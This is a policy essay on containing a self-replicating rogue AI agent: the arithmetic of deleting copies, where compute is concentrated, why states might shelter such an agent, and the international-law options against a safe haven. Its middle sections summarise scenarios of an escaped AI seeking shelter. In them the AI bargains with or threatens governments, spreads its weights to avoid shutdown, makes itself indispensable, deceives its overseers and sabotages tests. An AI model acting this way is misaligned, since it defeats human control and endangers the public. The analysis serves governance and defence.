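As an illustration, suppose the number of copies grows by 35% a day, slightly slower than in the earlier doubling example. Each day, participating countries find and delete half the copies they host, and other countries delete none.

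If there are 10,000 copies, 3,500 new ones appear in a day. When participating countries host 80% of the copies, they delete 4,000 and the total falls by 500. When they host 60%, they delete 3,000 and the total rises by 500. The total falls only while participating countries host more than 70% of the copies, which is the daily growth rate (35%) divided by the share of hosted copies they delete each day (50%).

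That threshold depends heavily on how quickly participating countries delete copies. If they deleted 80% of their copies a day, they would need to host only about 44% of all copies for the total to fall. If they deleted 35% or less a day, the total could not fall even if every country took part. Faster removal in participating countries can therefore make up for some refusals.

Now suppose one country is a safe haven, where nobody deletes the agent. It has room for 1,000 copies and is already full. The participating countries host the other 9,000, so they start with 90% of the copies, comfortably above the threshold. But because the haven is full, its copies place 350 new ones abroad every day.

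After a month, the participating countries are down to about 2,400 copies, but the number levels off at about 2,330, when their share of the total has fallen to 70%. From then on, they delete about 1,170 copies a day and the same number of new ones appear. Without the haven, they would have had about 70 copies left after a month and none after about eight weeks.

On these assumptions, the participating countries are left with about 2.3 copies for every one that the haven can run, or about 0.8 if they deleted 80% a day. A refusal therefore means the others must keep deleting copies indefinitely, and how many they must delete depends on how much hardware the haven has.

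### Where the computing power is

AI hardware is very unevenly spread. In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that about 75% of the computing performance in the large AI clusters it tracked was in the United States and about 15% in China. The Oxford data showed specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries.

The table applies Epoch's shares to the model, again starting with 10,000 copies. It assumes that copies spread within their own country while there is room, and that every country except the one named takes part.

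| Country that refuses | Copies it hosts at the start | World total after 10 days | World total after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | About 1,970 | Fewer than 1 |
| A small country with room for 20 copies | 10 | About 2,020 | About 67, indefinitely |
| China | 1,500 | About 31,800 | Limited only by hardware |
| United States | 7,500 | About 151,300 | Limited only by hardware |

The small country's refusal makes almost no difference in the first ten days, and in the long run it leaves a few dozen copies. A permanent team could probably handle those, but it would have to keep working, because 67 copies growing at 35% a day would pass 10,000 again in about 17 days.

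If China refused, the number of copies worldwide would still fall for two days, because the other countries host 85% of them at the start. Officials might mistake this for success. After those two days, the number of copies in China would grow by more than the other countries removed. If the United States refused, the worldwide total would rise from the first day.

A complete refusal by either country seems unlikely, since the agent would be attacking computers there too. China could refuse to share information or admit foreign experts and still delete the copies on its own territory. Other countries would be uncertain about its progress, but the refusal would do far less damage than the table suggests. Slow removal is a more likely problem in both countries, especially if companies resist shutting down data centres that earn them money.

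Epoch's figures also show where the hardware is, which may differ from where the copies would go. They cover only a fraction of the world's AI chips, may miss many Chinese clusters, and predate the latest wave of construction, including in the Gulf states. The biggest clusters are among the best defended, and nobody has published a reliable map of the neglected GPU servers that an agent could break into.

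### Small models and rented computers

The concentration of hardware in a few countries helps defenders only if the agent needs powerful machines. Cheap consumer devices are spread all over the world. Researchers at XLab, a Chinese security company, found devices from the Kimwolf botnet in more than 200 countries and territories. Brazil had the largest share, at roughly 15%. Reaching 70% of a network like that would require cooperation from dozens of governments.

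An agent on such devices would probably spread more slowly, which lowers the threshold. If the number of copies grew 10% a day, countries that deleted half of their copies daily would need to host only 20% of the total to stop the growth. But they would struggle to delete half, because few people notice that their TV box is infected. If they deleted only 5% a day, the total would keep rising even if every country took part.

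An agent or gang in a country with no suitable GPUs could also rent some in Virginia or Frankfurt. Rozenshtein notes that American export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software over the internet. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend those controls to remote use of restricted American technology.

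Copies on rented computers would be in a participating country, where the provider could delete them once it recognised them. The haven would give the agent a safe place from which to start again, which takes very little equipment. The largest AI model in the Palisade tests would fit on an ordinary laptop's drive, although the laptop could not run it at a useful speed. The model above therefore understates what a small haven could do if the agent's operators there had money and new false identities each week.

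No country could delete the last copy of an open-weight model, because anybody can download the weights again. Governments could still delete the running agents, close the flaws they used and keep their numbers low without every country's help. If an escaped model's developer had kept its weights secret, one country's refusal could prevent governments from eliminating it, because a single file on a server there would be enough to bring it back.

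## Why might a state shelter or help the threat?

A state might leave a dangerous AI agent running on its territory because it cannot stop the agent, does not know about it, does not believe the warnings, fears retaliation, relies on the system or profits from it. Other governments need to know the reason so that they do not threaten a state that lacks the engineers to stop the agent, or send engineers to a state that wants to keep it. Some writers on AI risk argue that a capable AI could persuade governments to protect it by offering them benefits. Such a bargain would be bad for most states, but some governments have sheltered dangerous people in return for less.

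### Six kinds of non-cooperating state

| State | Why the agent keeps running | What might change this |
|---|---|---|
| Unable | Too few skilled people, or no power over the companies involved | Engineers, money and equipment |
| Unaware | Nobody there has noticed it | A warning that lists the affected machines |
| Unpersuaded | The government doubts the danger or suspects the accuser's motives | Evidence that its own experts can test |
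| Coerced | The agent or its operators have threatened the government | Protection, and a private way to ask for it |
| Dependent | Important services would fail without the system | A replacement before the shutdown |
| Complicit for gain | The government gets money, technology or military help | A better offer, or penalties |

A government may be willing to act against the threat but unable to do much, as Costa Rica's experience suggests. In April 2022 the ransomware gang Conti disrupted its finance ministry and other agencies. The president declared a national emergency on 8 May, and in March 2023 the United States announced $25 million for the country's cyberdefences. Although Costa Rica was the victim rather than the host, a country in its position could hardly have cleared a self-spreading agent from its own servers without help.

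A state that isn't persuaded of the danger may be the hardest to deal with honestly. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models with almost no notice, so a foreign government might suspect that the next American warning about a dangerous AI was really an attempt to control who gets to use it. Governments also disagree about the danger itself. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want the world to build the capacity to halt AI development, but concede that there may be no consensus that a halt is needed.

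Evidence may also fail to convince a state that its AI is a threat. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, American diplomats tell China that its leading AI is deceiving it. They offer to prove this if they can examine the model's weights, but Beijing suspects a trick and refuses. The Americans then offer tests that China can run on its own machines. When the AI passes, they reply that it probably controls security in China's data centres and may have sabotaged the tests, so no result could now convince both sides.

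A state might shelter a misaligned AI because it is being coerced, which could look like complicity from outside. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a misaligned AI could seek bargaining leverage by hacking critical systems or stealing sensitive information. A government threatened in this way might hide the threat to avoid panic and because asking for help could trigger the attack. It would be strictly complicit, since it was knowingly sheltering the AI, but punishing it would put more pressure on it without removing the AI's threat.

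A state could come to depend on an AI without being threatened by it. In one ending of *AI 2027*, senior American officials talk to an AI adviser for hours a day and would find losing it disabling. A country that ran its hospitals or tax system on a similar model would have a practical reason to resist a shutdown, even if it fully believed the warning.

A government that profits from an agent has a strong reason to claim it can't stop it, so other countries will struggle to tell whether it is unable or unwilling. Offering help is an easy way to test the claim. A state that wants the agent gone has a reason to accept foreign engineers, while one that profits from it will tend to find excuses. But a secretive government might refuse to let foreigners into its networks while deleting the copies itself. The trend in the number of copies would be better evidence, if outsiders can measure it.

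### An AI that bargains with governments

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied risks from advanced AI, set out the bargaining argument in a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. The argument starts from distrust between the great powers. If the United States and its allies are well ahead in AI, countries that are behind may fear that they will soon be helpless, and would make large concessions to catch up. An AI that had escaped with its own weights would have the technology they wanted.

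Shulman imagines the AI contacting the leaders of North Korea, China or Russia. It asks for buildings, workers and server farms that it can control, and promises technology in return. The leaders would have little reason to trust it, so it first offers things whose benefits they can check immediately. It also points out that if they refuse, their rivals will keep pulling ahead, or another government may take the deal.

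The AI could also threaten states. Shulman argues that governments would hesitate to destroy its servers if it had shown that it could make a biological weapon capable of killing most people. It might also threaten individual leaders after using hacked systems to locate them. A state that agreed to help the AI could become too dangerous to attack, because the AI would improve the state's weapons and its ability to find enemy forces.

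Shulman draws a comparison with the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés had a small force, but local enemies of the Aztecs allied with him and made up most of the army that overthrew the empire in 1521. The Spanish later subjugated those allies too. *AI 2027* uses the same comparison. In its scenario, American intelligence agencies worry mainly that a rogue AI "might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection".

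No state shelters an escaped AI in *AI 2027*, which treats escape as possible but not the most likely course. Instead, the AIs bargain with each other. In one ending, the leading American and Chinese systems agree to support each other against humans. In the other, the Chinese system secretly betrays China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. In both endings, China had trusted its own AI rather than sheltered a foreign one.

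The fullest account of an AI courting governments is *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, an early 2026 scenario by a writer working with the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the United States shuts down a model called Agent-4, which then arranges for its weights to appear all over the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that Washington shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It concedes that they should not fully trust it, but promises that they can watch everything it does and unplug it, and hints that it could help them personally.

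Washington threatens trade restrictions and the expulsion of diplomats. It also offers to divide 15% of America's AI computing power among countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres, and to give them a strong model. Its closest allies accept. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and begin using Agent-4 cautiously for low-stakes tasks. They think the offer would leave them dependent on the United States, and it doesn't guarantee access to later models.

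Agent-4 then makes itself harder to give up. It helps criminals and terrorists so that governments need it for policing and cyberdefence, and some governments later give it control of drones and missiles. Within weeks, a state that began using the agent for gain depends on it.

The scenario's list of hosts is guesswork. Agent-4 is also far more capable than any agent involved in the incidents of 2026, and none of those agents is known to have approached a government. But rival states could fear American AI even if no AI were superhuman. Guest (2026) argues that if rivals see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may take extreme preventive action, even if the shift in power they fear is technically impossible. Leaders that frightened might also listen to an offer of help from an AI.

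A host might also not know that it was dealing with an AI. Patel suggested that an AI could pose as a criminal group that needed a server farm because ordinary cloud companies had turned it away. An official who took the group's money would be corrupt, but would not have decided to ally with an AI.

### Why the bargain might fail

Patel hoped that no government, not even China's or Russia's, would be stupid enough to accept what he called a "faustian bargain". An agent that breaks into foreign banks and hospitals can also break into the host's own, and the host would be giving it more machines to use. In the Agent-4 scenario, the host governments do badly, and the authoritarian ones eventually fall after the AIs betray them.

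Shulman was less hopeful, replying that the AI could argue that it was not hostile and that treating its partners well would require little sacrifice. He added that it could back these arguments with threats and superhuman negotiating skill. A government that already expects a rival to dominate it, or a dictator who expects a coup, could see a dangerous ally as the better gamble. Starting with low-stakes tasks would also make the decision seem less serious than it was.

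Even a government tempted to help the AI would have trouble believing its promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanation of why rational states sometimes fight when a settlement would suit both better. States are tempted to misrepresent private information about their strength and resolve, and they cannot commit to keeping an agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives the example of a country that expects its neighbour to become much more powerful. The country might attack now unless the neighbour can commit either to compensating it or to not growing stronger.

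Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's account to conflict between humans and AI and finds both problems especially likely in that case. People struggle to measure what an AI can do and cannot reliably read its intentions from its workings. Its abilities may also jump suddenly, so an agreement that reflected the balance of power last month might not reflect it now.

The commitment problem gets worse for a host as the deal proceeds, because every server the host provides makes the agent stronger and less dependent on it. The agent's good behaviour while weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is stronger, and no court could enforce the agreement.

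Trading in stages, as Shulman suggests, partly solves this problem. The host receives a weapon design or a batch of stolen secrets from the agent, checks it, and only then supplies more servers. Each side has a reason to continue as long as it needs the other. But the host would have to stop before the agent no longer needed it, and the host might not recognise when to do so.

A state that sheltered the AI also could not be sure of controlling it. Agent-4's promise that governments could unplug it offers little protection, because each government could unplug only the copies on its own territory. An agent that ran a country's cyberdefence could also hide its other activities from the people monitoring it. Countries far behind in AI would be the most tempted by the offer and would usually have the fewest experts to supervise the agent.

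These objections would probably persuade a well-informed government that had time to think. They are less likely to persuade a leader who fears assassination or whom the agent is paying personally. They are also much weaker if a criminal gang is using the agent, because the host can threaten to arrest the gang's members, which gives them a reason to keep their promises.

### When is joining worth it?

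A simple inequality brings these considerations together. Let *L* be what the state loses if the coalition against the threat fails. The coalition's chance of success is *p*₁ if the state joins and *p*₀ if it does not. Joining costs *c*, and the state gives up an offer from the AI with an expected value of *v*. The state joins if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* > *c* + *v*

The left side is the harm that a state's participation averts, and the right side is the burden of participating, which includes the cost of shutting down data centres and the risk of working with rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even joint safety research can expose sensitive technology and give a rival opportunities to do harm. Searching one another's networks for an AI agent would presumably expose more.

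A state weighing the AI's offer has to allow for broken promises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI promises benefits worth 60, and the state sees a 40% chance of receiving them and a 10% chance that the AI will turn on it and do extra harm worth 90. The offer is then worth (0.4 × 60) − (0.1 × 90) = 15. If the state put the chance of betrayal at 30% instead, the offer would be worth (0.4 × 60) − (0.3 × 90) = −3, and the state would be better off refusing. The objections above matter because they lower the offer's value.

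Suppose a state would lose 100 if the coalition failed. By joining, it would lose 10 and forgo an offer worth 15, so it would give up 25 in total. If its help would raise the coalition's chance of success from 50% to 80%, joining averts an expected loss of 30, and the state joins. If its help would raise the chance only from 20% to 30%, joining averts an expected loss of 10, and the state refuses. The state fears the threat equally in both cases, but in the second it expects the coalition to do worse without its help.

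That expectation can fulfil itself. Suppose five identical states face this choice, and the coalition's chance of success depends on how many join.

| States that join | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% |

A state loses 10 by joining and forgoes an offer worth 15, so it will join only if its help is worth more than 25. Its help is worth 30 if it expects the other four to join, but only 10 if it expects just two others to. If all five are optimistic, they all join, and each expects to lose 20 from the threat and 10 from joining, or 30 in total. If all five are pessimistic, nobody joins, and each expects to lose 95 but gets the offer worth 15, a net loss of 80. No state could then do better by joining alone, even though all would be much better off if they joined together.

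*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to build superintelligent AI as a "trust dilemma". Both players would rather cooperate, but if one defects, the other does better by defecting too. A trust dilemma is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting even when the other cooperates.

An AI, or a government directing one, could exploit the dilemma by raising its offer to just one of the five states. An increase from 15 to 21 would raise that state's price to 31, just above the 30 that its help is worth, so it would leave. The help of each remaining state would then be worth only 20, below its price of 25, so the others would leave too. A convincing false report that one state had accepted could have the same effect without any increase in the offer.

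States would help the coalition by deciding publicly, one at a time. Once four have visibly committed, the fifth joins. If only three have, the fourth joins because it knows this will bring in the fifth and raise the chance of success from 30% to 80%. The same reasoning applies back to the first state. The argument holds only if states can see whether the others have really acted, which is doubtful when a government can announce a shutdown and leave its servers on.

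States also vary more than they do in the example. If a state has few copies of the AI on its territory, its joining may raise the chance of success by only a percentage point or two, so it has little reason to accept even a small loss by joining. The coalition might have to compensate it. For a coerced state, the loss includes whatever the AI has threatened to do, and for a dependent state, it includes the service the AI provides.

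Guest's proposal would make the AI's offer less valuable to other countries. If the United States could credibly show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, they would have less need of an outside protector. Washington would face its own commitment problem in making that promise.

### Russia and the REvil gang

Russia has long tolerated ransomware gangs that attack foreigners. One of them, REvil, attacked the meat producer JBS in May 2021 and received an $11 million ransom. On 2 July it used software from the American company Kaseya to attack up to 1,500 businesses. President Joe Biden had raised ransomware with Vladimir Putin in Geneva in June, and he raised the issue again by phone a week after the second attack.

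On 14 January 2022, 196 days after that attack, Russia's security service announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected REvil members at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine 41 days later, and in April a Russian official said that Washington had closed the two countries' channel on cybersecurity. Russian courts convicted eight members. Four received prison terms of up to six years in October 2024, and the other four were released in June 2025 because of time already served.

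Russia could evidently have acted earlier but had not wanted to. The arrests did it little harm, and American goodwill was useful while the two governments were still negotiating over Ukraine. Once relations collapsed, Russia had almost nothing to gain from further help.

The comparison works best for an AI agent that criminals control. REvil's members had homes in Russia where police could find them, and their malware was designed to avoid computers set to Russian and several related languages, so Russia could tolerate the gang at little risk to itself. Police could not track a rogue AI to a home in the same way, and a state that sheltered it could not count on it to spare local victims.

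### North Korea's hackers

North Korea employs hackers rather than just tolerating them. Besides carrying out the Sony and WannaCry attacks, its hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 and, according to the FBI, about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. In March 2024, UN experts said they were investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. Russia vetoed the renewal of the experts' mandate that month.

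The UN has sanctioned North Korea since 2006, at first over its nuclear tests, but the country's hacking has continued. Sanctions may have made theft more attractive by cutting off other income. A country in that position has little trade left to lose, so an AI would not have to offer much in return for its help.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses North Korea's thefts as a model for how an escaped AI might raise money. Shulman makes the same comparison and notes that North Korea carries out these thefts with much weaker cyber abilities than the United States or China. He adds that stolen billions would not pay for a large army but could pay people to act for the AI.

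North Korea's hackers obey the government, which can hold their families responsible if they run away. The government would have no such hold over a rogue AI, so a regime this careful about controlling its citizens might be more suspicious of one than its record suggests. North Korea also has few powerful AI chips, so it could probably shelter only a small number of copies, although it could protect the agent's human helpers and keep the agent's files safe.

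### The Taliban and Osama bin Laden

On 15 October 1999 the UN Security Council demanded that the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden. American prosecutors had charged him over the bombing of two US embassies in August 1998. The Taliban refused, even after sanctions took effect a month later.

The Taliban sheltered Osama bin Laden partly because he was useful to them. He brought money and fighters, and his organisation, al-Qaeda, killed their most important Afghan opponent, Ahmad Shah Massoud, on 9 September 2001. Religious solidarity and a strong tradition of protecting guests also mattered. After the 11 September attacks on the United States, the Taliban asked for proof of bin Laden's guilt. In mid-October, with American bombing under way, they offered to discuss sending him to a third country if the bombing stopped. The United States rejected the offer,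 and the Taliban lost Kabul on 13 November, 37 days after the bombing began.

The Taliban also failed to control bin Laden. The 9/11 Commission reported that the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, had opposed attacking the United States. Bin Laden, whom Omar had sheltered for years, attacked anyway, and Omar lost his government as a result.

The Taliban's refusal to hand over Osama bin Laden suggests that a government may keep sheltering a threat even when the danger to itself is obvious. But the Taliban's loyalty was partly personal and religious, and an AI might not inspire anything like it. The Taliban could also have met the demand by handing over one man, whereas a government that surrendered one copy of an AI agent might still have hundreds on its territory without knowing it. Overthrowing the Taliban did not stop bin Laden from escaping to Pakistan, where American forces killed him in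 May 2011, almost ten years later. An AI agent could move its files to another country in minutes.

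## What can other states do about a safe haven?

When a dangerous AI agent keeps running in a safe haven, other states can offer help, demand action, impose sanctions, suspend some of their own obligations towards the haven and, as a last resort, use force. Help will usually be enough if the haven is a weak state that wants the agent gone, and it legally requires only that state's consent. Other states can penalise a nuclear power that refuses to act, but they probably have no lawful way to end its refusal within days. The law is also based on the assumption that a person or a government is behind an attack, so it fits a rogue AI badly.

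The steps below run roughly from the mildest to the most severe. A government in a hurry could take several at once.

| Step | Legal test | Likely speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the haven | Its government consents | Days | The haven suspects the helpers of spying |
| Demand that the haven act | It knows about the harm and could reasonably stop it | Days to demand, years to win in court | It denies that it knew, or that it has a duty |
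| Sanctions that break no obligation | None, unless a treaty forbids them | Days to impose, often years to work | They push the haven closer to the threat |
| Countermeasures | The haven has broken international law | Hours or days | The haven retaliates, or turns out to be innocent |
| Emergency action under the plea of necessity | There is no other way to avert a grave and imminent peril | Hours or days | Other states copy the excuse |
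| Security Council orders | The Council finds a threat to peace, and no permanent member vetoes the text | A day to several months | A veto, or slow compliance |
| Force | An armed attack, with no adequate alternative to force | Hours or days | War |

### Help for a state that cannot act

Foreign engineers who wipe servers without the host country's permission may violate its sovereignty. Under the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), permission prevents such a violation. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, wrote the Articles to set out when a state has broken international law and what the consequences are. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as established law.

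Consent covers only what the state agreed to, so a short written agreement should list the servers and specify whether the engineers may copy the disks before wiping them.

A haven could ask for outside help. Costa Rica did so after its ransomware attacks, turning to Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain, according to Chatham House. Since 2018 the US military has also sent teams to search other countries' networks at their governments' invitation, including Ukraine's in the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion. Such a team could probably arrive within days if the two governments already trusted each other.

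Trust is the difficult part, because a team that can search a ministry's network for an agent can also copy the ministry's files. A government worried about this might prefer engineers from a neutral country.

### The Corfu Channel case

If a government refuses help and does nothing, other states can argue that it is breaching its duty of due diligence, which requires a state not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights. The leading case began on 22 October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949) records that 45 sailors died and 42 were wounded.

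The Court never established who had laid the mines. Britain said that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's agreement, but the judges found this unproven. They still held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because nobody could have laid the mines without Albania knowing. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, the work took at least two hours, and Albania was watching that coast closely. The Court relied on a state's duty not to knowingly allow such use of its territory (IILJ, *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania*, 2016). Albania should have warned approaching ships but did not.

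This reasoning would help a state that was under attack from an AI agent and did not know who had released it. The state would need to show only that the haven's government knew about the agent and failed to act. The Court also accepted circumstantial evidence, because a victim can rarely collect direct proof inside another country's borders.

However, a government can overlook a program on a rented server much more easily than a minelaying ship. The simplest way for other states to establish that the government knows is to send it a list of the affected machines and keep proof of delivery. A warning through an incident channel could also serve this purpose.

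Britain also lost part of the case. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel against Albania's express wishes and cut loose 22 mines. It said it wanted to secure them before anyone could remove them. The Court unanimously held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, but it treated Albania's own failures as extenuating circumstances and imposed no penalty beyond that declaration. Breaking into foreign servers to delete an agent and save the evidence would be a close parallel. A government might reasonably conclude that doing so would be unlawful but would have few consequences.

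The judgment came 900 days after the explosions, and Albania did not settle the damages until the 1990s. The Court can order interim measures sooner. Eighteen days after Ukraine filed a case in February 2022, the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia ignored the order.

### Is due diligence binding in cyberspace?

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by legal experts at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre, treats due diligence as a legal obligation in cyberspace. It concludes that a state must take feasible steps against seriously harmful operations from its territory once it knows about them, but does not have to monitor all its networks in advance. The manual is influential but not itself legally binding.

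Governments disagree about whether states have a general duty of due diligence. *Police Your Own* (Strasberg and Gherezghiher, 2025) lists France, Ireland, Costa Rica and the African Union among those that accept the duty. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general obligation, but believed a state should take reasonable steps once notified of harmful activity. Britain and Israel had similar doubts. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* also lists New Zealand and Canada as doubters, although Strasberg and Gherezghiher read Canada's position as accepting the duty.

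The European Union listed due diligence among the existing rules in its July 2026 *EU statement UN Global Mechanism ICTs international security first substantive session*. It also said that more than 100 states had published views on international law in cyberspace, alone or jointly. Not all of those states necessarily accept a duty of due diligence.

Some of the countries most likely to want to act against a haven doubt that a passive haven is breaking the law. If the United States denies that there is a breach, it can hardly justify countermeasures, which are lawful only in response to one.

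Human rights law might offer a way around the dispute. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states' duty to protect life covers a misaligned AI that people no longer control, as well as dangers that spread from a state's territory into other countries. On this reading, the duty applies even if there is no human attacker. But the United States has long resisted the idea that human rights treaties protect people outside its territory, and human rights courts usually take years to rule.

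### When does the attack become the state's own?

A safe haven that merely fails to stop an attack is responsible for that failure, but not for the attack itself unless the attack legally counts as the haven's own conduct. This distinction affects how much of the damage the haven must pay for and whether victim states may use force against it.

Under the 2001 Articles, anything an army or ministry does in its official role counts as the state's conduct, even if it exceeds its orders. The conduct of private people counts if they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts their conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control", which Tsagourias (2025), in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors*, takes to mean that the attack could not have happened without the state's input. A government that gives a criminal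 gang shelter, money and servers would therefore often be responsible only for helping or tolerating the gang, not for the gang's attacks.

A government whose army released an agent could not escape responsibility by saying it had lost control. Marques (2026) argues in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* that a state is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable effects of AI it deploys, regardless of its intent. Spreading beyond the target is one such effect, since the Stuxnet worm spread well beyond the industrial equipment it was apparently built to attack. Only a highly unusual manipulation of the AI by someone else might break the chain of causation. The Articles excuse a state when an irresistible or unforeseen event makes it impossible to meet its obligations, but not if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk.

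These articles are much harder to apply to a rogue AI that no state released. The article on instructions and control refers to "a person or group of persons", which does not describe an AI agent. The article on assistance covers only a state that knowingly helps *another state* commit a wrong. It would apply to a government that hosted a foreign army's agent, but not to one that gave servers to an AI acting for itself.

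American law has a similar gap. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil says that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently.

The officials who supply the agent's servers and electricity act for a state, so the gap in international law is smaller than it appears. Lawyers can judge the officials' conduct directly, as a breach of due diligence. They would have more trouble making the haven pay for every hospital the agent attacked. The haven could close the gap by publicly claiming the attacks as its own, but it would have little reason to do so.

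### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law. Victim states might suspend an aviation treaty with the haven, freeze its central bank's assets or disrupt its government's computers. Ireland notes that the response need not be of the same kind as the violation, so a state without hackers could still use economic measures.

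The measures must be proportionate to the injury, respect fundamental human rights, be reversible as far as possible and end when the haven complies. Normally the victim must first call on the haven to comply, announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, but the Articles let it take urgent steps without the announcement and the offer. Costa Rica goes further and thinks a state can skip any of these procedures if they would defeat the purpose of the measures. That could easily happen with an AI agent, which might move its copies if it learned of the plan.

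Remotely deleting the agent from the haven's servers is hard to justify under these rules. Countermeasures are supposed to pressure a government into acting, whereas deletion acts in the government's place, much as the Royal Navy did when it cleared mines from the Corfu Channel.

Strasberg and Gherezghiher propose that other states direct countermeasures at a haven's government if it could act but will not, and target the attackers directly if it cannot. This makes practical sense because economic pressure cannot make a government act if it has no engineers to do the work. But they concede that measures aimed directly at non-state attackers are controversial.

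The proposal also assumes that a state unable to act has broken its duty, but due diligence requires reasonable effort, not success. A poor country that is doing its best has arguably done nothing wrong, in which case no other state may take countermeasures against it.

States and lawyers have also long disagreed about who may take countermeasures. A small victim state may have no way to put pressure on anyone, and many lawyers read the Court's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* as barring other states from acting for it. Estonia's president argued in May 2019 that other states should be able to. Delerue's *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* counts 11 states that had taken a position by February 2025. Only Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland clearly supported some form of the idea. France rejects it, and Canada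 does not think there is enough state practice to permit it.

Delerue thinks part of the confusion comes from mixing two arguments. One is that some breaches wrong the whole international community, so any state may respond. The other is that a victim may ask other states for help, whatever rule the attacker broke. The 2001 Articles did not settle either argument. Hofer (2025) notes in *Third-Party Countermeasures* that the question was contentious when the commission drafted the Articles, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has revived it.

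*Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* suggests a compromise in which states that have not been injured may not take countermeasures themselves but may help the victim take its own. If Costa Rica were the victim, for example, a German team could prepare the operation and a Costa Rican official would carry it out.

This dispute matters less for a self-spreading agent than for an ordinary cyberattack, because most states that wanted to act would soon be victims themselves. It matters most in the first few days, when the agent has hit one or two countries and others want to stop it before it reaches them.

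### The plea of necessity

Necessity may be the most useful legal defence for a state that acts against a rogue AI, because it does not depend on the haven or anyone else having done wrong. Under the 2001 Articles, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the world as a whole. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, and it may still owe compensation even if the plea succeeds.

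In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker, ran aground outside British waters and leaked oil towards Cornwall. Britain tried to salvage the ship and disperse the oil, then bombed the wreck ten days later to burn the remaining oil. No country protested, and the International Law Commission later cited the case as an example of necessity. Deleting an agent from servers in a country whose government was not responding would be a similar emergency measure.

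Courts apply the plea of necessity narrowly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use it to abandon a dam project, partly because the danger was not imminent and Hungary had helped bring about the situation. If an American company's carelessness had released an agent, other states could argue that the United States had contributed to the danger. Deleting the agent would also have to be the only way to stop the harm, which is hard to argue if network companies could disconnect the servers.

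States disagree about whether remote deletion needs a legal justification at all. Thailand's July 2025 position, summarised in CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, applies sovereignty in full to cyberspace and treats operations well below the level of force as wrongful. Britain has said it sees no separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace. A permissive reading of the law is dangerous because any government could break into foreign networks and claim to be pursuing an AI.

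### Sanctions

States can also put pressure on a haven through retorsion, the legal term for acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as ending aid, withdrawing ambassadors or stopping sales of AI chips. They don't need to prove wrongdoing unless a treaty obliges them to provide the trade or aid in question, which makes retorsion attractive while attribution is still uncertain.

Governments can impose such measures quickly. Four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and the European Union blocked dealings with Russia's central bank and immobilised much of its foreign reserves, though the war continued. Some lawyers think these steps went beyond retorsion and needed to be justified as countermeasures.

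Sanctions over a wanted suspect have taken years to work. UN sanctions took effect against Libya in April 1992 because it would not surrender two men suspected of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya handed them over in April 1999.

Sanctions on computing might work faster than general trade sanctions. If foreign companies stopped renting servers to customers in the haven and stopped selling it GPUs, fewer new copies could run there, whether or not its government gave in. Existing copies would keep running, though, and the country's hospitals and universities would also lose access to foreign servers and new GPUs.

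### Orders from the Security Council

The Security Council can replace these disputed duties with a clear one. Its binding decisions override other treaties, so an order to shut down a spreading agent would bind even a state that denied having any duty of due diligence.

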